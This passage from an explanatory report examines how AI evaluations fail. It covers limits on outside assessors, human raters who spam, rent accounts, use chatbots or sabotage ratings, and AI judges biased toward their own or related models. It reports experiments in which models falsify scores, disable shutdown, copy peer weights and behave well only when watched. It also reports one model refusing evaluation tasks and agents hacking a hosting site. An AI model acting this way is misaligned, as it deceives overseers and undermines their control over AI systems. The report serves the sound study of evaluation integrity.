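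Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are more detailed. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

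According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense if a report would reveal a weakness that attackers could use. But if OpenAI launches the model during the delay, people will start using it before they can learn of the problem.

Critics are more concerned about what OpenAI's assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone with a complaint about the company.

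OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, because an assessor could have excellent access to a model and still miss what the staff know about it.

The Gujarat auditors also scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly during the visit and switch them off afterwards. The trial kept the audits scheduled but made the re-checks unannounced. OpenAI's assessors have no obvious equivalent of a surprise visit, because OpenAI must agree to the scope of what they examine.

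### Could Gujarat's remedies work for AI companies?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with ties like these.

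The Gujarat results give some reason to worry less about social ties. Psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial, yet the same audit firms reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed. This is only partly reassuring, because random assignment must also have weakened many of the personal ties between auditors and plants. The criticism about revocable authority is harder to answer, because bank supervisors are backed by a government that can compel a bank to let them in, and METR has no such backing at Anthropic.

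Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators. METR's assessment at Anthropic took over eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and a newly assigned team would have to learn much of what METR learned from scratch. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning or rotating auditors for periods longer than a year. An outside body could assign assessors to AI companies this way and pay them from a common fund, so that no company could end an assessment because it disliked the results.

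Re-checks would be even harder, because outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis when most of the key evidence is secret, whereas a second team can sample the same chimney ten days later. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions, so they will seldom be able to contradict one another. A second assessor with the same access could repeat a sample of the first assessor's work, as long as the company did not choose the sample.

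Even an honest assessment may change little if it has no consequences. Gujarat's plants cut pollution only where an accurate report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. At present, a bad report would mainly damage an AI company's reputation, and the company would decide for itself whether to delay or change a model.

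## Human raters hired through contractors

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the small teams of outside assessors who work with them, but they know little about most of the far more numerous people who rate their models. Contractors recruit these raters online and have other people review their work. Journalists have reported failures in this arrangement at Scale AI, at its subsidiary Outlier and among contractors working for OpenAI. In all three cases, the rule-breakers seem mainly to have wanted easy money, and nobody has shown that they damaged a model.

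*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a typical rating job, in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A rater picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several possible answers. A rater with an agenda might try to choose which conversations to rate, unlike at PLOS ONE, where authors could steer papers towards a friendly editor. But the prompt appears only after the rater has picked a task, so it is unclear how far anyone could choose by subject.

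### Spam on the Bulba project

Scale AI recruits people to label data and rate AI outputs. Between March 2023 and April 2024, it ran a project for Google called Bulba Experts, which was supposed to use specialists in the relevant fields. In June 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* reported, based on internal documents, that contributors had flooded the project with what Scale called spam, including gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated reasoning. Landymore summarizes the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

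Scale was meant to recruit qualified people, and queue managers on its Remotasks platform were meant to review and approve their work. A former queue manager told *Inc.* that clients asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled that Scale's allocation team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, and that these spammers spammed every task. There were too few reviewers to track them down. Many spammers collected their pay, and some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

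Supervisors noticed the problem. They received memos with instructions to reject or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT text. Country bans are crude because they exclude honest workers along with spammers and give both a reason to pretend to be from elsewhere.

Scale denies that bad work reached its customers. It told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam". The documents show that supervisors looked for spam, but not how much the supervisors missed. The payments to spammers don't prove that bad work reached customers, since Scale could have paid for the work and discarded it later. A count of the spam in the data that Google received would settle the question, but none is public.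 Landymore wonders whether the spam explains some of the mistakes in Google's AI-written search summaries, but has no evidence for this.

Google and OpenAI both stopped working with Scale around the time of the report. The timing suggests they left because of Meta's investment in Scale rather than the quality of Scale's work. Meta, which competes with both companies, had just bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut ties within days of the investment.

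Scale also left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs, some of them editable, according to Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. If outsiders could edit a project's instructions, they could change what all of its raters looked for without bribing any of them. There is no report that anyone did so.

### The trade in rater accounts

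Scale's Remotasks platform stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024. Many Kenyans had worked on it, and some say they now do the same kind of work under other people's names. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts, mostly for Outlier, another Scale platform. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada or Italy earns far more than one in Kenya or India. The registered owner passes the identity check, someone in a poorer country does the work, and the two split the pay.

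Outlier is meant to prevent this by checking identity documents, phone numbers and locations. But an identity check when an account opens can't establish who will use it later. Taskers, as the workers call themselves, said they get around the location checks by connecting through home internet addresses in the account owner's country.

The reporters investigated the market undercover:

- Posing as a Spanish resident, they let a man with a Kenyan phone number start opening an account in their invented name. They broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo ID.
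- They tried to buy an account for $70. The seller took the money, then another $30, then demanded $50 more and never handed over an account.
- Posing as a Romanian account owner, they offered taskers 40% of the earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the offer. One said that a Canadian owner already gave him 50%, and another sent images of his work on an Italian account.

This is good evidence that the market exists, but it is a poor guide to the market's size because the sellers have reason to exaggerate, and at least one was a thief. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups that offered accounts, about 40 of which have been removed for breaking Facebook's rules. It also found that some of the accounts for sale were fake. Nobody has published an estimate of how many ratings come from rented accounts.

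AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that it verifies every contributor's identity and watches for suspicious behaviour. These checks evidently catch some people. One man who said he managed a team of taskers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had found them.

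When raters work through rented accounts, the developer no longer reliably knows who they are. It can't effectively ban someone who can rent another account, and 40 accounts that look like independent raters may all belong to one team. The ratings themselves may still be good. One tasker pointed out that poor work gets accounts suspended, and a good mathematician in Nairobi may well rate mathematical answers better than the Italian whose name is on the account.

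AlgorithmWatch goes further and warns that criminal networks are taking over account management. Its evidence is thin. A member of one group invited the reporters to join a credit card fraud, but that doesn't show who runs the account trade in general. The article concludes only that account managers and taskers "may belong to or be attached to criminal networks".

### Raters who let an AI do the rating

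OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI in their work, because OpenAI is paying for human judgement, but some use it anyway. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) bases this on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two said that people had lost their jobs for it, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

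Other contractors review the raters' work for signs of AI use, including repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many dashes) and unusually fast completion. The reviewers' instructions forbid automated AI detectors as unreliable, which casts some doubt on Scale's use of ZeroGPT. Reviewers also may not tell a rater why they suspect AI use, because that would help cheaters hide it.

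How much AI-made work passed these reviews is unknown, because the documents and interviews concern people who got caught. The reviews could miss a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, because a choice lacks the recognizable style that a written critique may have. The rater could copy the chatbot's choice, write a short comment in their own words and wait a few minutes before submitting it.

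The reviewers may also mistake honest work for AI writing. One contractor told Cox that when contractors post examples in a chat channel and ask whether they are AI-written, "usually the answer is yes". But the people in the channel have no way to learn whether they were right, and an honest rater with a slightly mechanical style can't easily rebut a suspicion that nobody will explain. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, says it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI.

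Raters who secretly consult the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, as do AI judges built on the same model. If OpenAI's raters consult ChatGPT to evaluate ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI is paying them for ratings generated by the model they were hired to evaluate.

### Cheating for pay and sabotage

Raters cheat for pay when they collect money for ratings they didn't honestly make, whereas sabotage means giving wrong ratings in order to change a model. The Bulba spammers, the account renters and the dismissed OpenAI contractors were all cheating for pay. Most of them were presumably happy for the model to turn out well, as long as they got paid.

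A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes tried to sabotage the models' training by choosing the worst answer on purpose. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous account, with no measured effect. No public case shows a rater, or a group of raters, successfully changing how a model behaves.

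The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that sabotage is rare. A rater who was dishonest on only one subject would look like a good rater with a few odd opinions, and a developer that caught them would have little reason to announce it. However, journalists learned about the ordinary cheating from leaked documents and colleagues who talked, and a large organized effort would probably have left similar traces.

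Cheating and sabotage also call for different remedies. A cheat weighs the money gained against the risk of losing the job, so better pay and more frequent checks should help, as they seem to have done with Gujarat's auditors. A saboteur who cares about the result may accept dismissal to achieve it. Money has little influence on such a person, as with the supervisors in the economic model who share the agent's aims.

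### What wrong ratings do to a model

The damage depends much more on where the wrong ratings fall than on how many there are. In the earlier example, honest raters chose the better answer 90% of the time, which gave it a lead of 2.20 in the reward model's scores. If spammers who click at random take over 30% of the comparisons, the better answer wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% of the time, and its lead falls to ln(0.78/0.22) ≈ 1.27. The better answer still scores higher, and it would even if spammers made up 99% of the raters. More data can repair much of the harm. To distinguish two answers of nearly equal quality as reliably as before, the developer needs about 1/0.7² ≈ 2 times as many comparisons.

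Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 concern doses of medicine, and 600 comparisons go to raters who always choose the worse answer.

| Where the 600 wrong ratings fall | Better answer wins, all subjects | Better answer wins, medicine doses | Score gap, medicine doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong ratings | 90% | 90% | 2.20 |
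| Spread evenly over all subjects | 89.5% | 89.5% | 2.14 |
| All on medicine doses | 89.5% | 36% | −0.58 |

The overall figures in the last two rows are identical, so a developer that monitored only the average would see no difference between a trivial problem and a dangerous one. About 445 wrong ratings, less than half a percent of the total, would be enough to make the worse answers about medicine doses score higher. This assumes the reward model learns about doses only from those 1,000 comparisons. A real reward model also learns from related subjects, which could correct the error or spread it to questions about other medical treatments.

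Training the final model can then magnify a small bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace this step by step in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human ratings.) If 20% of ratings come from people whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for it rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. Where ratings were evenly split, 53% now favour that kind of answer, and the score gap is about 0.12.

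Developers usually penalize the final model for moving too far from its starting version. If λ is the strength of this penalty and training reaches its ideal end point, the odds that the model gives the favoured kind of answer instead of the other are multiplied by

e^(0.12/λ).

The 3-point bias in the ratings raises the odds by about 13% when λ = 1 and more than triples them when λ = 0.1. Real training never reaches the ideal end point exactly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20% and the 15 points as illustrations and have not measured such a bias in any deployed model.

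### Pressures that raters share

This kind of bias can arise without a saboteur if raters make similar mistakes for similar reasons. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier research on existing preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that agree with the user's stated views. This preference is one source of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

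Working conditions could add other shared biases. In September 2025 *The Guardian* published interviews, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025), with ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates and moderates the output of Google's AI products. One rater said her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words. Another said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Raters who have no time to check facts will probably reward answers that sound confident and well organized, and raters with the same time limit are under the same pressure to do so.

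Lack of expertise could have a similar effect. In December 2024 Google told contractors that raters could no longer skip prompts they lacked the knowledge to judge. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One rater had to check an answer on astrophysics, and another had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though neither knew the subject. If non-experts find the same wrong answer plausible, their errors will be concentrated in specialized subjects, where they can do the most harm and few colleagues can notice them.

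All of this testimony comes from people unhappy with their jobs, none of whom measured how their ratings changed. But their complaints are consistent. In 2023 a worker at Appen, then also a Google contractor, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". The CWA, a union with an interest in the matter, quotes a writing evaluator at GlobalLogic who felt "treated like a robot".

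Google says the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, bad ratings at GlobalLogic would mislead Google about how good its models are, which could lead it to release one that isn't ready, but they would not train a model to behave badly.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distress has a more specific effect, leading raters under sustained strain to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user at once. If they are right, this preference should grow as raters see more disturbing material, and the resulting models should differ most in how they answer people in distress and little in how they answer neutral questions. Only the companies have the records needed to test the first prediction, but outsiders could test the second on public models.

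Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and little is known about whether they also compare answers. The *Guardian* article describes Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas who joined GlobalLogic expecting a writing job and at first mostly assessed summaries. She later had to moderate violent and sexual text full-time, with ten minutes for each task, and suffered panic attacks. Her case shows that a contractor may move people from ordinary rating to moderation. For the effect that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk fear, people would also have to return to rating afterward or see distressing prompts while comparing answers.

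Shared conditions also reduce how much a developer learns from a large workforce. If N raters work in equal groups of n, and ρ is the correlation between the judgements of two raters in the same group, they provide as much information as

N/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation among raters of AI outputs. It also affects only how precisely the developer can estimate raters' preferences. If all the groups share a bias, hiring more people will produce a more precise estimate of the wrong answer.

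### Three votes from one contractor

A developer can guard against a bad rater by having several people judge each item and taking the majority view. Suppose that three raters judge an item, and that each is compromised with probability 10%, independently of the others. The majority is compromised if two or three of them are, which has probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that one contractor supplies all three raters, and that there is a 10% chance it has been captured. Either all three raters are compromised or none is, so the majority is compromised 10% of the time. The second and third votes cost money but add no protection. With five raters, the majority would be compromised only 0.9% of the time if the raters were independent, but still 10% of the time if they all came from this contractor.

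Using two contractors doesn't help if one of them supplies two of the three raters, because that contractor alone decides the majority. To get back to 2.8%, the developer needs one rater from each of three contractors that are each independently captured with probability 10%. Even three contractors may not be enough, because the same team could cast votes through more than one of them. The Facebook groups that AlgorithmWatch observed traded accounts for several companies, including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific.

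GlobalLogic's raters don't always vote independently. If two of them disagree about an item, they hold a "consensus meeting" to resolve it. One worker told *The Guardian* that in practice the more domineering rater bullies the other into changing their answer. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, said that such collaboration can improve accuracy but that more confident or motivated people may sway the result. If the more forceful rater always wins, the final verdict is only as reliable as that person's judgment, even though the record shows two people in agreement.

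This also limits what a contractor can learn by comparing raters. Checking agreement helps catch random clicking, because spammers will often disagree with everyone else. But raters who share a bias agree with one another, so an honest rater who gets the item right stands out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about the biases that strain might cause.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

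If wrong ratings get past the reviewers, the developer may still be able to limit their effect during training. Several research groups have shown that deliberately falsified preference labels can mislead a model trained on them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence for a common form of training that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

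Their defence doesn't try to identify the false labels. It calculates how strongly each comparison would pull on the model if its label were reversed, which depends only on how different the two answers are. It then removes the K comparisons with the strongest pull. If N is the original number of comparisons and d is the strongest pull among those left, any K false labels can shift a training step by at most

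Kd/(N − K).

Removing comparisons also changes the training, because it discards many correct labels. A gentler version keeps all the comparisons but gives the most influential ones less weight.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on 160,000 comparisons, 30% of which had reversed labels. They scored how far the resulting model's preferences among 100 possible answers to each prompt differed from those of a model trained on correct labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the reversed labels were on the most influential comparisons, the score was 0.155 without a defence, 0.064 with reduced weights and 0.018 with removal.

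A developer is unlikely to repeat that success, because the 48,000 most influential comparisons, which the defence removed, were exactly the ones with false labels. When the false labels were instead chosen to push the model towards a particular behaviour, removing comparisons gave the best score, 0.118. This was only 9.3% better than the 0.130 scored by an ordinary method that just keeps the model close to its starting version. Reducing the comparisons' weights improved on that method by 4.9%.

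The models in the main tests also had only a few hundred adjustable numbers, so the results may not carry over to a large language model. Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test and don't present it as an estimate of how common false labels are. At lower rates, their defence could do more harm than good, because it also discarded correct labels, and losing them sometimes outweighed the protection.

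The developer must also guess K. The mathematical guarantee fails if the guess is too low, and good data is thrown away if it is too high. Scale's public statements and the OpenAI contractors' estimate of "tons" provide very little basis for that guess. Knowing who supplied each rating would help more, because the developer could drop one bad team's work and keep the rest, but rented accounts hide who did the rating.

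## AI judges that favour or resemble the systems they judge

A developer that has lost trust in its human raters may want to replace them with AI judges, which don't get tired, rent out their accounts or click at random to save time. But in experiments, some models have falsified an evaluation to save another model from shutdown. Even without a motive to favour a model, AI judges tend to prefer text that resembles their own and to make the same mistakes as the models they check.

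### Models that protected other models from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested whether a model would evaluate another model honestly if an honest result meant the other model would be shut down. According to Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the study covered OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and three Chinese models, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

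In each test, the model worked as a "critic" at a fictional AI company. It had to score the work of another model, its peer, or manage the server that held the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Documents in the simulated workplace showed that the company would shut the peer down if it failed, and the researchers made sure that an honest critic would fail it. The critic was not instructed to protect its peer.

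A critic could protect its peer in four ways: by giving a false score, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying the peer's weights to another server, or behaving honestly only when it believed people were watching. The researchers varied how well the two models had worked together before. According to *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, each pair had a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 in the company's records. The false-score rates are differences from a baseline, which should remove ordinary marking errors.

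All seven models protected their peers at least some of the time. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro used all four methods and copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. Dietrich (2026) reports in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* that GPT-5.2 gave false scores and disabled shutdown at moderate rates regardless of its relationship with the peer, but didn't copy weights. Protection was much less common, but still occurred, when the two models had a bad history.

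Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would end in a shutdown and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Refusing openly damages oversight less than giving a false score, because the developer knows it still needs an evaluation and can get one elsewhere. But an overseer still fails at its job if it decides for itself which checks to carry out.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often an AI judge would lie about a score. The highest ones are for disabling a shutdown or moving a model's weights, which a judge in a monitoring chain shouldn't have the access to do. The judge's verdict also usually decides whether one action goes ahead, not whether another model continues to exist.

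Models were also more likely to disable their own shutdown mechanism when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 1% of trials alone and 31% with a peer. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same pattern in a separate experiment with a no-peer control. The rate rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer that tests its judge without a peer could therefore get a misleadingly reassuring result.

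### Role-play, solidarity or reluctance to do harm

One objection is that the scenarios prompt the behaviour they are meant to test for. Shortly before the study came out, Google DeepMind reported that earlier experiments on self-preservation had depended largely on prompts stressing how important the model's goal was, and that scheming fell to almost nothing without such language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained none. The team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in two programs that companies use to build real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights.

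This answers the complaint about wording but not the broader one about artificiality. A critic that reads about a trusted colleague facing shutdown is in a situation that resembles a story, and a model trained on human writing may simply continue it. The researchers list role-play as a possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data and an overgeneralized idea of harm from safety training. They also mention "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) or even something like AI solidarity.

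Song says the practical implications are the same whatever the cause. That is true once a critic has falsified a score, but the cause matters for predicting when it will happen again. If the models are playing a role, they may falsify scores only in response to dramatic cues, which most evaluation jobs lack. If they are reluctant to do harm, they could falsify scores wherever a bad verdict would hurt someone.

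The replication tested the solidarity explanation by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, critics protected humans about as much as other AIs. This is strong evidence against loyalty to AI in particular. The result is consistent with a general reluctance to harm colleagues, but also with role-play, since loyal colleagues are common in stories about humans too.

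The replication confirmed that critics protect peers, and do so more when they have a good history, in five of the original seven models. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points away. The samples were small (the post gives both 50 and 100 runs per condition). The original researchers then reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up and could not reproduce their earlier numbers either. Google may have altered the model in the meantime. If so, a developer that uses another company's model as a judge can't assume that earlier tests of it still apply.

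Newer models behave similarly, but no simple trend has emerged. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less than smaller ones. More reasoning before acting increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in the newer Kimi K3. When the Kimi models protected a peer, they usually acknowledged in their written reasoning that this conflicted with their instructions, then justified doing it anyway. That makes simple misunderstanding unlikely, although the finding relies on another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, which classified most of the reasoning.

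Training against the visible behaviours may only change their form. The replication followed OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, through three stages of training. The total rate of misbehaviour changed little (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%). But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation, which is harder for a developer to catch, rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may develop differently.

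The closest case outside experiments is an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the replication, the agents had built a message board and took unauthorized actions to help one another. This makes it harder to dismiss help between models as a product of artificial scenarios. But the agents were workers helping other workers, so the incident provides little evidence about whether a judge would falsify a verdict.

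Dietrich proposes removing model names from everything a supervising model reads. Nobody has tested this against peer-preservation, and the replication gives some reason to doubt it would work, because if critics protect human colleagues too, hiding which model they are judging may not change much. Hiding the judge's history with the model and the consequences of a low score would probably be more useful, although a judge that can search a company's files might still find them.

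### Judges that prefer their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output, or output from a related model, higher than it deserves. It is difficult to measure mainly because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, solve this by comparing judges instead of answers. They used four families of freely downloadable models and had each family's judge compare answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge read its own answers, because a different model in its family wrote them. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with ties counting as half.

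| Family that wrote the answers | Share won with the same family's judge | Average share won with the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

Simply comparing the scores a judge gave its own family's answers with those it gave other families' answers would have been misleading, because the answers differed in quality. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, and the other judges gave them only 42.1%. The Yi judge gave them 49.7%, close to the 50.1% it gave the other families' answers on average, so this comparison would make it look fair. The same comparison would make the Qwen judge look twice as biased as it is, because Qwen's answers were the best.

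The average lift of 6.7 points is modest, but it is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known ranking. A worse problem was that the judges changed their verdict 55.4% of the time when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. A judge guessing at random would change its verdict only half the time, so these judges must often have been choosing answers by their position.

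Familiarity is part of the explanation for self-preference. Language models assign a probability to each successive piece of text, and Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per piece to that judge. When they adjusted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they do not claim that familiarity causes the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only highly predictable texts and still found self-preference. On its scale, where 1 means no self-preference, judges scored 1.48 on a programming benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark.

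Hiding the author's name should do little if judges respond to the text itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding names removed only about 8% of the bias in judgements of medical answers. Even a Qwen model whose answers were ranked first in fewer than 1% of judgements ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found nearly the opposite. They had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not influence the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true. The two results are compatible if judges respond to both familiar text and authorship labels, and the text has the stronger effect when there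 is enough of it.

Programming agents often review work they have just done, and they can rate it too favourably. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same action both when a user presented it in a new conversation and when it appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own work. The models often rated the action more favourably in the second setting, especially when the work was bad and the model really had just produced it.

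When models rated code in a new conversation, they scored working code above faulty code 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated their code in the same reply that contained it. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after following malicious instructions hidden in a file. Neither telling a model outright that it had written the code nor giving it more time to reason made much difference.

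A developer can avoid much of this bias by opening a new conversation for each review. The developer might not realize this is necessary, because a standard test uses examples that other models or people wrote, and the bias is much weaker with those. The judge would pass the test and then do worse when reviewing its own work.

### Judges that favour the models they helped to train

Developers often have a strong model write answers and then train a smaller model, the student, to imitate them. If the same strong model later judges the student, it may favour the student's answers because they resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

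They had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of a small student model on each set of answers, and had the students compete in pairs on two sets of test questions. If W_own is the share of contests that a student wins when its own teacher judges, and W_other is its share when the rival's teacher judges, its leakage score is

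(W_own − W_other)/(W_own + W_other).

The score for a pair is the average over its two students. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, the score is 20%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the leakage scores averaged 23.6% for one type of student and 27.9% for another. With Llama and Gemini, they averaged 16.4% and 21.9%. But the GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no leakage (−0.1% and 1.7%), perhaps because the two models have similar writing styles or preferences. Using the same model as teacher and judge therefore doesn't always distort a comparison, and the distortion depends on which other student is in the comparison.

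Leakage falls as the judge and the teacher become less closely related. The figures below are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for a developer that wants an independent judge. A judge's preferences can pass through an intermediate model to a student that was never trained on the judge's own answers. Companies rarely publish where their training data came from, so a developer might choose another company's model as a judge without knowing that its own model had been indirectly trained on that judge's outputs.

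The judges did no better than guessing when asked whether a text came from their own student. But a small program that Li and colleagues trained to match texts to students was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so the teachers had clearly left traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Rewriting did not help in a more realistic test that compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. Li and colleagues measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured its student than it wrongly favoured the rival. The gap was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 with a prompt intended to reduce bias and 18.7 with rewriting. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3. A developer could also use such judges mainly for questions with definite answers, since leakage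 was smallest in mathematics and larger in writing and programming.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Self-preference and preference leakage bias a judge's subjective assessments. Correlated errors can also affect its judgements of fact, because a judge that makes the same factual error as a worker will mark the worker's mistake as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult exam questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine AI judges then decided, without an answer key, whether the written answers were right. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's.

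To measure similarity, they first calculated how often two models would agree by chance. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If A is the actual agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, their similarity is

(A − C)/(1 − C).

If the two models actually agree 91% of the time, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

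Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which could explain some of the pattern, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. They note that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores.

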